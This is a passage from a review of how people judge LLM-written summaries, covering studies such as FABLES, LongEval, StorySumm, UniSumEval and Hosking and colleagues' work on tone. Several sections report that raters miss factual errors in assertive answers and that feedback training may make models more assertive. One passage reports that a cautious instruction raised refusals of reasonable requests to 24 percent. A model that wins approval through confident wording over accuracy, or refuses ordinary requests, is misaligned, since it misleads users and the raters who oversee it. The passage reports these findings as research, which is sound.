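To check the marks, Chang and colleagues had the same four people review marked passages from summaries of books they hadn't worked on. The reviewers agreed that 79.7 percent of the passages were confusing, but they saw the first rater's question before deciding, which may have made the passages seem more confusing. Nobody measured how many problems the raters had missed, because each summary had only one rater. When GPT-4 marked errors in the raters' place, reviewers confirmed 78.2 percent of its marks. Using GPT-4 makes coherence much cheaper to measure, but like the raters, it didn't see the books.

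The four raters also compared pairs of GPT-4 summaries, one from each method, and chose the better summary overall. They preferred the merged summary 54 percent of the time and the incremental one 44 percent. With only 100 pairs, that gap could easily be due to chance. They preferred the merged summaries' structure by 59 to 35 percent, but the incremental summaries' level of detail by 83 to 11 percent. Some raters accepted a less coherent summary in exchange for more detail. That preference is reasonable, but they couldn't tell whether the extra detail was true.

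### Readers who checked each claim

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, avoided paying for the reading by recruiting people who had already read the books for pleasure. Through Upwork they found 14 native English speakers who reported having read recent books, and they bought electronic copies of 26 of these, nearly all of them novels. They used recent books because famous novels, and summaries of them, are probably in models' training data, although readers of famous novels would have been easier to find. Wu and colleagues had already run into this problem when their model, given a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the characters renamed, still wrote "Voldemort" for "you-know-who".

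In February 2024, five models summarized the books, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 short claims. The raters labeled each claim as faithful, partly supported, unfaithful or impossible to verify. They explained each label and, where possible, quoted evidence from the book, which they could search on screen.

| Model | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
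| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% |

Only four or five of the 130 summaries were entirely faithful (the paper gives both figures in different places). If each whole summary had been rated simply accurate or inaccurate, nearly all would have been rated inaccurate, which would have hidden the large difference between Claude 3 Opus and Mixtral.

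Kim and colleagues analyzed 205 unfaithful claims. About 39 percent concerned the state of a character or relationship, such as a claim that a young man's father is pressing him to join the family business. Another 32 percent concerned events. Most of the rest concerned causes, characters' thoughts, or the book as a whole, such as a claim that a largely linear story is non-linear.

Only 37 percent of the unfaithful claims directly contradicted something in the book, and half required indirect reasoning to disprove. One summary of R. F. Kuang's *Yellowface* claimed that a mother confronts the main character after discovering that she has sold the daughter's manuscript. The rater rejected this because the confrontation never happens. No single sentence in a novel proves that something doesn't happen, so a rater who hadn't read the book could search it for a long time without being sure.

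Kim and colleagues found that the quotations readers gave as evidence often had too little context for someone who hadn't read the book to judge the claim. Some claims about themes or style would have required quoting the entire book. Kim and colleagues also tested models as raters on 723 claims about seven of the books. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of unfaithful claims the model catches with the share of its objections that are correct. A perfect rater scores 1. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 when it saw only the readers' quotations and 0.39 when it saw the whole book. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.58 with the whole book, which Kim and colleagues considered too low to rely on.

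The human raters may have made mistakes too. They worked partly from memory and were instructed that they shouldn't need to reread the book for most claims. A rater who had forgotten a subplot might accept a false claim about it.

Checking five summaries of one book took a rater about 11 hours and cost $200, or $40 per summary. The whole project cost $5,200, not including the original reading of the books. Paying the same hourly rate for 12 hours of reading per book would roughly double the cost.

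### Disagreement among people who know the source

For two of the books, Kim and colleagues hired a second reader to judge the same 115 claims. The two readers agreed on 91 percent of them, but kappa was only 0.62 because most claims were faithful.

The readers disagreed on only 10 claims, but there were also few errors. If the readers had used only two labels, and had each objected equally often, these figures would mean that each objected to about 15 claims and that they shared about 10 of those objections. On that rough estimate, even someone who has read the book rejects about a third of another reader's objections.

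Some disagreements come from the wording of the claims. Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, studied summaries of 32 short stories by amateur writers, which raters could read in full. One summary has aliens abducting a character. The story strongly suggests this but mentions only strange figures, so some raters accepted the claim and others rejected it. All three raters gave the same verdict on 73 percent of the sentences in model-written summaries and 76 percent of those in human-written ones, a difference that could be due to chance. With two possible verdicts, 73 percent unanimity means pairs of raters agreed about 82 percent of the time on average.

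When a model rewrote claims to remove ambiguities, agreement rose by 21 percentage points. This suggests that ambiguous wording caused much, but not all, of the disagreement. Subbiah and colleagues also had a model write sentences meant to be unambiguous. All three raters agreed on only 56 percent of these, and the researchers attribute many of the remaining disagreements to rater mistakes.

### What a list of claims leaves out

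Checking a summary's claims can't reveal omissions, because the claims cover only what the summary includes. A model could get a perfect score by making a few safe statements about the main character. Kim and colleagues therefore also asked the raters for a general comment on each summary.

Raters complained of missing information in 52 percent of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus, the most faithful model. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were almost as faithful as each other, but raters complained of omissions in 65 percent of GPT-4's summaries and 81 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's. Depending on the model, between a third and two thirds of the summaries lacked key events. These figures are probably too low, since the raters didn't list every omission. Raters also noticed that at least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much space to the end of the book and too little to the beginning.

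Comments on the whole summary helped identify omissions but were a poor guide to accuracy. Nearly every summary contained at least one claim that its rater hadn't marked as faithful, yet the comments mentioned factual problems in only 58 percent of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 85 percent of Mixtral's. The raters may have thought the other errors too minor to mention, but someone who read only the comments would not have known about them.

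A checklist is another way to look for omissions. In *Gavel* (2026), raters recorded what summaries of legal cases contained under 26 headings, without reading the case documents. This took about an hour per summary, even though they started from a draft by GPT-5. A checklist can show that a summary lacks an expected item, but raters would still need the documents to check whether the items it contains are true. A checklist for novels would also be harder to write, because novels have less in common with each other than court cases do.

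### Newer models

Later models can take in a whole book at once. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), for example, puts the full text in the prompt. This avoids the accumulation of errors in Wu's method, but human raters still have just as much to read, and much of the recent work uses models as raters instead.

In *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025), models summarized 50 books from memory. DeepSeek-R1 based its summary of Philip K. Dick's *The Man in the High Castle* on the television series instead of the novel. Llama 3.1, used as the rater, flagged the plot as having little to do with the book. A person who had seen the series but not read the novel might well have approved the summary.

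*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) prompts a model to check each sentence of a summary against an excerpt from a novel for wrong names, wrong relationships and unsupported additions. This is much easier than checking against the whole book, but an excerpt can mislead a rater the way the passage from *Pride and Prejudice* misled Wu's model.

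The most recent study with human raters, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), compared human-written summaries with summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 1,820 texts that people evaluated, 300 came from Chinese web novels, and the rest were scientific papers, news articles, recorded talks and European laws. Three crowd workers, who had passed a qualifying test based on expert ratings, scored the summaries of each text from 1 to 5 on four qualities and ranked them overall.

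The raters ranked the human summary above the model's in 66 to 90 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. They scored human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and informativeness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies overrated models because a single overall preference mixes fluency with substance. Their results only partly support this, because the overall rankings also favored the human summaries. Raters can therefore give an overall verdict without being swayed by fluent prose, though scoring faithfulness and informativeness separately may have drawn their attention to substance.

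The score differences are averages over all five kinds of text, so they don't show how reliably people judged the summaries of novels. None of these later studies had readers check summaries by 2025 or 2026 models claim by claim against books they had read. The error rates that Kim and colleagues measured therefore apply only to models from early 2024, and newer models may make fewer errors.

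## The same summaries rated whole and clause by clause

Kim and colleagues' readers labeled claims and commented on whole summaries but gave no overall scores, so their work can't show whether raters are more consistent when they score a whole summary or judge its parts. That comparison requires both kinds of judgment on the same summaries. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) collected both in *LONGEVAL*, for 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers.

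The researchers first surveyed 162 papers from 2018 to 2022 that tested models on summaries averaging at least 150 words. Of these papers, 73 percent included no human evaluation of long summaries. Among the 44 that did, 37 had raters judge each summary as a whole and 6 had them judge smaller parts. Thirty-three used several raters per summary, but only 12 reported how well the raters agreed, and only 2 released the ratings. For most of these comparisons, readers can't tell whether other raters would have reached the same result.

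Nine of the 44 papers relied on crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Krishna and colleagues tested well-reviewed Mechanical Turk workers on clauses, half of which contained a planted error. The workers were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Freelancers with professional writing experience, hired through Upwork, scored 90 percent.

### Two scores for each summary

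The stories came from *SQuALITY* (2022), a collection of science fiction stories from the 1930s to the 1970s, each 3,000 to 6,000 words long. A person wrote one summary of each story, and two versions of BART, a model with 340 million parameters, wrote the others. The summaries of the biomedical papers were the papers' own abstracts and the outputs of two other small models, LongT5 and BigBird-PEGASUS. All four models are far weaker than current ones and made many more errors.

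For the stories, Krishna and colleagues reused whole-summary scores from *SQuALITY*. Three freelancers had scored each summary's correctness from 1 to 100, with the human and model summaries side by side. For the biomedical papers, the researchers hired three new freelancers, two with biomedical doctorates, to score each summary from 0 to 5. The instructions suggested 15 minutes to read a paper, 5 minutes for each of its three summaries, and 5 minutes to adjust the scores.

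For the other method, the researchers split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, which mostly produced clauses. Three raters decided whether the source supported each clause, and each rater's score for the summary was the mean of the verdicts:

F = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) / n

Here n is the number of clauses, and Fᵢ is 1 if the rater accepts clause i and 0 otherwise. A rater who accepts 17 of 20 clauses gives the summary a score of 0.85, or 85 on a 100-point scale.

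To measure consistency, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the three raters' scores for each summary, which is roughly how far the scores lie from their average. These are the averages over all summaries, in points out of 100:

| Summaries | Scored whole | Scored by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, less copying | 11.7 | 9.3 |

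The last row covers summaries for which the researchers stopped the models from copying six words in a row. Without that restriction, the models took most of their wording from the paper, and a rater can confirm a copied clause by finding it in the text. That probably explains some of the consistency in the row above.

From these figures Krishna and colleagues conclude that raters agree more when they judge clauses, and they recommend the method for long summaries.

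### How averaging reduces the spread

A mean of many verdicts varies less than a single verdict, even when the verdicts are worthless. Suppose that raters never open the source and accept each of 20 clauses at random with probability 0.8. The standard deviation of their scores is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) ≈ 0.089

or 8.9 points out of 100, although the raters agree only by chance on which clauses are wrong. With just three raters per summary, the calculated figure comes out lower still, at about 7.9 or 6.5 on average, depending on which of the two usual formulas one uses. Raters who guessed could therefore have produced spreads close to the 6.8 and 7.3 in the table.

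The whole-summary scores have the opposite problem, because each step on a scale from 0 to 5 is worth 20 points out of 100. If two raters give a summary a 4 and the third gives it a 3, the standard deviation is 9.4 or 11.5 by the same two formulas. An average of 11.8 is about what we would see if one rater in three usually differed from the others by a single step, which is fairly good agreement for such a coarse scale.

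A better test is whether raters differ less about a summary than the summaries differ from each other. Krippendorff's alpha measures this, and it stays near zero when raters guess, no matter how many clauses they judge. Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *LongDocFACTScore*, report an alpha of 0.61 for the averaged clause verdicts on LongEval's biomedical summaries, so the raters agreed fairly well on which summaries were more faithful. There is no published alpha for the whole-summary scores, because Krishna and colleagues compared the two methods by standard deviation, but anyone could calculate it from the ratings they released.

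Averaging can also make ratings more reliable, because random errors partly cancel while real differences between summaries remain. In their own study, Bishop and colleagues had experts judge three sentences from each summary of a scientific paper. Alpha rose from 0.76 for single sentences to 0.82 for the average of three on biomedical papers, and from 0.54 to 0.70 on papers from physics and related fields.

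### Agreement on individual clauses

LongEval's appendix reports how well raters agreed on single clauses, before any averaging. Kappa was 0.74 for the stories and 0.53 for the biomedical papers. All three raters gave the same verdict on 82 percent of the story clauses and 74 percent of the biomedical ones, compared with the 25 percent expected if they had all flipped coins.

The raters must have largely agreed on which clauses within a summary were wrong, because kappa was 0.74, much higher than if they had agreed only on which summaries were bad and rejected clauses in those at random. In *SQuALITY*, the average correctness scores were 94 for human summaries and 45 and 35 for the two versions of BART. If raters had accepted clauses at random at those three rates, kappa would have been only about 0.27.

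The number of clauses per summary has to be estimated. Krishna and colleagues say that a 24-word summary contains two or three. The model-written biomedical summaries average 194 words, according to *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (2025), which implies 16 to 24 clauses. Human summaries in the story collection average 227 words, or 19 to 28 clauses. A figure of 20 is therefore realistic, and it allows a rough division of credit between averaging and agreement. If raters accept a share p of the clauses, and their disagreements on different clauses are independent, the spread is

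√(p(1 − p)(1 − kappa) / n)

With p at 0.8 and kappa at 0.74, the spread is about 20 points for a single clause and 4.6 points for 20 clauses. With 20 clauses but no agreement beyond chance, it is 8.9 points. The raters' agreement therefore cuts the spread roughly in half, while averaging over 20 clauses cuts it to less than a quarter, so most of the low spread that Krishna and colleagues report comes from averaging.

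The actual spread of 6.8 points is above 4.6, perhaps because disagreements cluster. A rater who is strict about one clause is probably strict about others, and one who misunderstands an event in a story may misjudge every clause that mentions it.

The two methods also used different people. The clause raters had scored at least 85 percent on the test with planted errors, but the whole-summary raters had been selected in other ways. Krishna and colleagues hired new people to score the biomedical summaries whole, since people who had just checked every clause might score differently. The precaution was sensible, but it means some of the difference in spread may come from the raters. Randomly assigning people from a single pool to the two methods would have avoided both problems.

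### Which system is better

Both methods ranked the systems in the same order. For the stories, human summaries came first, then BART given relevant sentences from the whole story, then BART given only the story's opening. For the biomedical papers, when copying was restricted, the order was human, LongT5, BigBird-PEGASUS. When copying was free, LongT5 scored above the human abstracts because it repeated so much of the paper word for word.

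Three systems scoring 94, 45 and 35 are easy to rank, so this result is little evidence about systems with similar scores. Clause verdicts gave more precise estimates of how strongly various automatic scores correlated with human ratings of the biomedical summaries. The uncertainty from the choice of raters averaged 0.15 with clause verdicts and 0.35 with whole-summary scores. A developer could also gain precision by hiring more people to score whole summaries. If their errors were independent, averaging the scores of about seven raters would reduce the spread from 18.5 points to 7.

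Clause verdicts show where the errors are, an advantage that does not depend on spread. Their main drawback is that the formula gives every clause the same weight. If a summary of a clinical trial has 20 clauses and one of them states that the drug worked when it didn't, the summary still scores 95. A person scoring it whole could reasonably give it a 1 out of 5. Krishna and colleagues considered giving important clauses more weight but note that importance varies between fields and between readers.

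### Judging only half of the clauses

Checking every clause of a long summary is slow, so Krishna and colleagues tested what happens if each rater judges only a random sample. They simulated this by discarding some of the verdicts they had already collected. Scores based on half the clauses correlated with the full scores at a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89. This means that, ignoring ties, the two sets of scores put 89 to 94 percent of pairs of summaries in the same order.

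Some of this correlation is automatic, because the full score includes the verdicts used for the half score. The test shows that sampling loses little information, but it can't show that either score is accurate.

When each rater judged a different half of the clauses, the spread between raters rose by 30 to 40 percent. That is about what averaging half as many verdicts would produce, since the increase would be 41 percent if the verdicts were independent. Giving raters different halves also adds some spread. When biomedical raters judged 30 percent of the clauses or fewer, their scores varied more than the whole-summary scores did.

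Krishna and colleagues warn that sampling may miss problems in summaries with very few errors, though they thought this hardly mattered for the error-prone models of the time. It matters more now that models make fewer errors. If a summary has a single wrong clause and three raters each judge a random half of the clauses, there is a one-in-eight chance that none of them sees it and an even chance that at most one does, which is too few for a majority vote.

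### Planted errors and highlighted passages

To measure accuracy, the researchers altered 50 clauses in human-written story summaries by swapping a name or negating a statement, then adjusted the surrounding text so that the summary didn't contradict itself. Raters judged these clauses along with 50 unaltered ones. Some raters saw highlighted passages in the story that a program had matched to the clause, some saw highlighted passages the researchers had picked by hand, and some saw no highlights.

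| Highlights | Accuracy | Kappa | Median time per clause | First five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41 seconds | 116 seconds |
| Chosen by program | 92% | 0.64 | 48 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 0.63 | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |

The highlights made raters faster on the first few clauses but no more accurate. Even perfect matching didn't help, so the program's errors can't be the whole explanation. After judging several clauses, raters knew the story and no longer needed the highlights to find their way around it. Five raters answered questions afterwards, and most said they had to read the entire source. Highlights helped them confirm a correct clause, but before rejecting one they still had to search the rest of the text for support.

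The 93 percent accuracy is for swapped names and negations, which are relatively easy to catch, and the raters had qualified for the job on errors of the same type. In Kim and colleagues' study of novels, by contrast, half of the unfaithful claims took indirect reasoning to disprove. More importantly, nobody scored the altered summaries whole. LongEval therefore provides evidence that clause raters are accurate on simple errors, but not that they are more accurate than people who give one overall score.

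The times suggest that judging a summary clause by clause need not take much longer than scoring it whole. Twenty clauses at 41 seconds each take about 14 minutes. The suggested time for whole-summary scores was 35 minutes for three biomedical summaries, or about 12 minutes each. The comparison is rough because the texts differed.

### High agreement on summaries with missed errors

Raters can agree on nearly every sentence and still miss errors. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) applied three methods to the same 96 short-story summaries, which were written by GPT and Claude models up to GPT-4 and Claude 3. In the first, three freelancers judged every sentence. In the second, three of the researchers judged whether each summary was faithful and then discussed their disagreements. In the third, three other freelancers read a list of possible errors drafted by GPT-4 before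 judging the whole summary.

Agreement (kappa) was 0.85 for the sentence verdicts, but 0.27 for the researchers before discussion and 0.23 for the freelancers with GPT-4's list. Raters are especially likely to disagree on a yes-or-no verdict on a whole summary, because a rater who overlooks one bad sentence gives the opposite verdict from a rater who notices it.

Despite their high agreement, the sentence raters accepted a summary that said the narrator of a horror story dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day. He actually lures a woman to his home to kill her and eat her heart. He means his lines about winning her heart literally, but this becomes clear only at the end. The error is obvious once someone points it out, but a rater who checks the sentence against the opening of the story will find plenty of support for it.

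The researchers missed errors too. They rejected 13 of the 14 summaries in which all three freelancers had marked the same sentence, but only 11 of the 21 in which just two had, though the freelancers may have been wrong about some of those 21. Subbiah and colleagues found that each method caught real errors that the others missed, and recommend combining several methods to decide what is true.

### Sentence verdicts with help from a model

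*UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) had summaries of a much wider range of texts judged sentence by sentence. Nine models, from BART to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1, summarized 225 texts of nine kinds, including news, meetings, government reports, and the collections of stories and biomedical papers LongEval used. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each sentence. To help them, the researchers highlighted the most relevant 30 percent of the source and showed them Claude 2.1's verdict with a one-sentence reason.

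Alpha averaged 0.60 but ranged from 0.78 for how-to articles and everyday conversations to 0.42 for biomedical papers, with 0.48 for the science fiction stories. LongEval's raters had reached kappas of 0.53 on papers and 0.74 on stories from the same collections. They judged clauses instead of sentences, had more relevant experience, and saw summaries by weaker models, and any of these differences could explain the higher agreement. Splitting a summary into parts evidently doesn't guarantee agreement when the source is long or technical.

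Claude's help raised agreement. In a separate comparison, alpha was 0.28 when raters saw only the highlights, 0.55 when they also saw Claude's verdicts, and 0.63 when they saw its reasons as well. But three people who all defer to the same model will agree with each other whether or not the model is right. Lee and colleagues inserted test items with known answers to catch people who did this, and raters did reject 19 percent of the errors Claude reported. However, they found an error in only 2.6 percent of the sentences Claude had passed. Claude may have missed very few errors, or raters may have stopped looking once they saw that Claude had passed a sentence. Comparing raters who worked with and without Claude on sentences with known errors would show which explanation is right.

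Lee and colleagues also measured completeness, which LongEval did not. GPT-4 Turbo drafted a list of key facts for each text, other models and then people removed unsuitable facts, and raters marked which of the remaining facts each summary contained. On reports, biomedical papers and stories, the nine models averaged 93 percent for faithfulness but only 32 percent for completeness. Claude 2.1 scored 99 and 32, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 98 and 45. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest for completeness, but it may have had an advantage because it drafted the lists, so its summaries could match its own idea of what was important.

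### Whole-summary scores from selected raters

People can also score whole summaries consistently. For *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu and colleagues had crowd workers score whole summaries on four qualities. Alpha for faithfulness was between 0.72 and 0.78 on all five kinds of text, higher than the 0.60 for sentence verdicts in UniSumEval and the 0.61 for averaged clause verdicts on LongEval's biomedical summaries.

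To get this agreement, Liu and colleagues first had candidates score 20 sets of summaries that an expert had already scored. Candidates passed if their scores correlated with the expert's at 0.65 or better on every quality, and only 167 of 787 did. During the study, the researchers checked agreement after every 20 samples and sent reminders about the standards whenever alpha fell below 0.70. They also excluded anyone whose scores correlated with the other raters' at less than 0.60, and they calculated the published figures after these exclusions. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the selection, which could have excluded a rater who noticed errors that the others missed. Still, the result suggests that careful selection and training may improve consistency as much as splitting summaries into parts.

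To check the human scores, Liu and colleagues ran four automatic methods that split summaries into claims and look for evidence in outside sources. These methods scored human-written summaries 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average, in line with the raters' faithfulness scores for whole summaries. As in LongEval, judgments of whole summaries and of their parts favored the same side, although here a program judged the parts.

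The choice of evidence mattered more. On news articles about scientific papers, human summaries scored below the average of the five models when the programs accepted only the paper as evidence, but not when they could also use outside knowledge. Liu and colleagues attribute this to journalists' habit of adding true background that isn't in the paper. LongEval instructed raters to count such additions as errors. In its example, a summary of an article on vitamin C is wrong to say that apples contain it if the article never mentions apples.

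## How confident wording affects error detection

Splitting a judgment into smaller questions helps only if raters can answer each one on its merits. A rater who likes an answer's tone may be less likely to mark a false statement in it, and the error labels would then have the same bias as an overall score. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared overall scores with error labels on the same outputs, then changed the outputs' tone to see whether the labels changed too.

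### Which errors lowered overall scores

The outputs came from three tasks: summarizing a news article, writing a product description from an Amazon listing, and answering how-to questions based on WikiHow titles. Four models from 2023 did the tasks: MPT 30B, Falcon 40B, and two sizes of Cohere's Command model. Including the human-written text from each dataset, there were 900 outputs.

Crowd workers saw two outputs at a time. One group scored each from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A separate group gave yes-or-no verdicts on ten types of error:

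- harmful content
- faulty grammar or spelling
- exceeding a chatbot's role, for example by giving personal opinions
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring instructions on format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- inconsistency, meaning that the output misrepresents information in the request
- self-contradiction

Four raters judged each output. The researchers averaged their scores and took the majority verdict on each error, then fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the errors:

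predicted score = b − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀)

Here eₖ is 1 if raters marked error k and 0 otherwise, b is the predicted score of an output with no marked errors, and the weight wₖ is the number of points error k subtracts from the predicted score. Refusals had the largest weight. Factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller weights, and four error types had none.

Raters may have cared about errors that received a weight of zero, because the researchers used a Lasso regression, which shrinks every weight and sets weak ones to zero. With the usual formula and their setting of 0.01, the regression takes about 0.01 / (p(1 − p)) points off the weight of an error that occurs in a share p of outputs, if errors are unrelated to each other. An error found in 1 percent of outputs would have to lower the rating by more than a full point to get any weight, and the four types without weight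 were also the rarest. The same formula takes about half a point off the weight for refusals, which raters marked in 1.9 percent of outputs, but less than 0.2 off the weight for factual errors, which they marked in 6 percent. Refusals still received the largest weight despite the larger reduction.

The low weight for factual errors may mean that raters noticed the errors and thought them minor, or that most raters didn't notice them. If one rater in five notices an error and deducts one point for it, the average score falls by 0.2 points, the same as if every rater noticed it and deducted an average of 0.2 points. The regression also treats any error that the labeling group overlooked as absent.

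### Changing the tone of an answer

For the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models extra instructions that raters couldn't see. The instructions were to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to use simple words, as if for a child, or to use long words and technical terms. The same four models and Llama 2 13B Chat wrote 1,500 outputs with and without these instructions. A third group of raters confirmed that the instructions changed the tone as intended, but they also found simply worded outputs less assertive.

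When asked how to make sloe gin, the larger Command model gave a plausible recipe but wrongly described sloes as prune plums. They are the fruit of the blackthorn. With the cautious instruction, it said it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained ordinary gin instead, wrongly adding that distilling removes the alcohol. Its admission that it knew little gives readers more reason to check the second answer for mistakes.

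Changing an output's tone can also change how many errors it really contains, so the researchers carefully labeled 300 of the outputs themselves. They left refusals out of the comparison because the cautious instruction had raised them from 3.5 to 24 percent. The table gives the percentage of outputs marked with each error.

| Version | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowd | Inconsistency, researchers |
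|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Simple | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Complex | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

The researchers found factual errors in twice as many assertive outputs as cautious ones, but crowd workers marked errors in less than a third as many assertive outputs as cautious ones. A developer with only the crowd's labels would have concluded that an assertive tone made the models more accurate.

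The researchers' percentages come from small samples. They match 6 of 48 cautious outputs and 14 of 57 assertive ones, so the assertive outputs may not really have contained more errors. Crowd workers, however, marked 22 percentage points fewer factual errors than the researchers in assertive outputs and only 5 points fewer in cautious ones, and the difference between those gaps is probably not due to chance. The gap was 16 points for outputs with no instruction, which is too close to 22 to tell apart with samples this small. The experiment is therefore good evidence that raters treat hedged answers differently, but weaker evidence that extra confidence hides errors that a neutral tone would reveal.

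*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports that people rely less on an AI's answer when it contains a hedge such as "I think", but rely on plain answers even more than on emphatically certain ones. In the experiment, bilingual participants saw the start of an answer to a hard geography question and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied too much on confident answers in all five languages tested, and were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese, where hedging is common, than in English. Deciding whether to check a short answer is a different task from finding errors in a long one.

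Trusting a confident tone makes sense if models are more accurate when they sound confident. Rathi and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answer multiple-choice questions and state its confidence. It was slightly more accurate when it sounded certain, but about 15 percent of its most confident answers were wrong. Two Llama 3.1 models were no more accurate when they sounded certain than when they hedged.

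The labels in the table also can't show whether crowd workers found more of the real errors in cautious outputs or just marked more of these outputs as false, whether or not they contained errors. They gave cautious outputs the lowest quality scores, and may have marked some as false because they seemed weak. Comparing the crowd's and the researchers' labels for each output would show which explanation is right.

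### First impressions, time and knowledge

Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly form an opinion of the whole answer, which then affects how they judge each type of error. Their main evidence comes from control items, which showed a request with an output written for a different one. Raters correctly scored these outputs lower than the other output in the pair over 97 percent of the time. But they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the request and the form included an instruction to judge factual accuracy regardless of it.

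Some raters may have misread the question. If someone asks for a description of a kettle and gets a description of a blender, a rater could reasonably say that its statements are false of the kettle. Raters also didn't mark more repetition, refusals or formatting errors in the control items, which they would have done if a bad first impression affected every label. Perhaps impressions matter mainly for errors that are hard to check, because raters who haven't checked have to guess.

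The researchers report a second effect, called priming. The raters who labeled errors also gave overall scores, and these scores were more closely related to the errors than those from a group that gave only overall scores. This might affect which model scores higher. For example, raters marked inconsistency in 3.1 percent of MPT's outputs and 8.1 percent of Falcon's. The group that gave only overall scores rated Falcon slightly higher (3.79 to 3.76), while the group that labeled errors rated MPT higher (3.77 to 3.66). These differences are tiny, though, and a rater's scores would match their own error labels better than another rater's even without priming.

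Lack of time is at least as plausible an explanation for the missed errors. Raters earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs they checked, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes on a pair. They had to read both outputs and the request, which could be a whole news article, then look for every type of error in both outputs. They were also supposed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. By comparison, LongEval's raters took about 41 seconds to check one clause.

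Lack of knowledge explains fewer of the missed errors than confident wording does. Crowd workers missed most cases where a summary misrepresented the article above it, even though spotting these errors requires no outside knowledge. They also missed most repetition, marking it in 1.2 percent of assertive outputs and 3.2 percent of complex ones, while the researchers found it in 10.5 and 15.2 percent. Complex wording had no clear effect on the crowd's factual labels.

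Some of the factual errors may have been too minor for raters to bother with. Calling sloes prune plums does little harm to someone who already has the right fruit, whereas a refusal leaves the user with nothing. This could justify the regression weights, but it explains the missing labels less well, because raters only had to mark whether an error was present. They may still have disagreed with the researchers about how small an error was worth marking.

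The majority rule probably also accounts for some of the shortfall. If each of four raters independently noticed 30 percent of the errors, and a tie counted as half an error, the combined labels would contain only about 22 percent of the errors.

Haste can also make raters rely more on first impressions, since a rater with no time to check an answer has little else to judge it by. A study could separate the two effects by paying raters to take as long as they need and testing whether assertive answers still get fewer error labels.

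Training on such scores could make models more assertive. Across the outputs, assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Command at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, since the two models differ in much more than their training on human feedback. Two of the three researchers also worked at Cohere, which makes Command, the model that did better in this comparison.

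### What untrained raters look at

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 crowd workers to judge whether short stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a model. Each worker read five texts of a little over 100 words. They were right 58 percent of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 50 percent when it was GPT-3, which is no better than guessing. About half of their answers were "definitely" one or the other in both cases, so they were no less confident when the model was GPT-3.

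The researchers sorted the reasons raters gave in 150 of the responses about GPT-3. Of these reasons, 47 percent concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and 25 percent concerned content. The rest concerned what people believed machines could or couldn't write. Raters sometimes cited the same feature, such as formal language, as a sign of a human author and as a sign of a machine.

Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on another 1,170 people. Instructions to watch for repetition and factual errors, and not to be misled by grammar or style, had no significant effect. Practice on three examples with explanations worked best. It doubled the share of raters' reasons that concerned content to 50 percent, but raised accuracy only to 55 percent. The share of "definitely" answers rose to about 65 percent, so the training increased raters' confidence more than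 their accuracy.

Spelling is a reasonable clue to who wrote a text, and raters might read differently if asked to find false statements. Raters may also have done no better than chance because GPT-3's short texts were about as good as the human ones. The training results are more relevant to error detection because they suggest that a few minutes of instruction can change what raters pay attention to without making them much better judges.

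### Models that copied ChatGPT's style

In 2023, several groups trained small, openly available models on ChatGPT's answers and claimed that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, built such imitation models from GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70 percent of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

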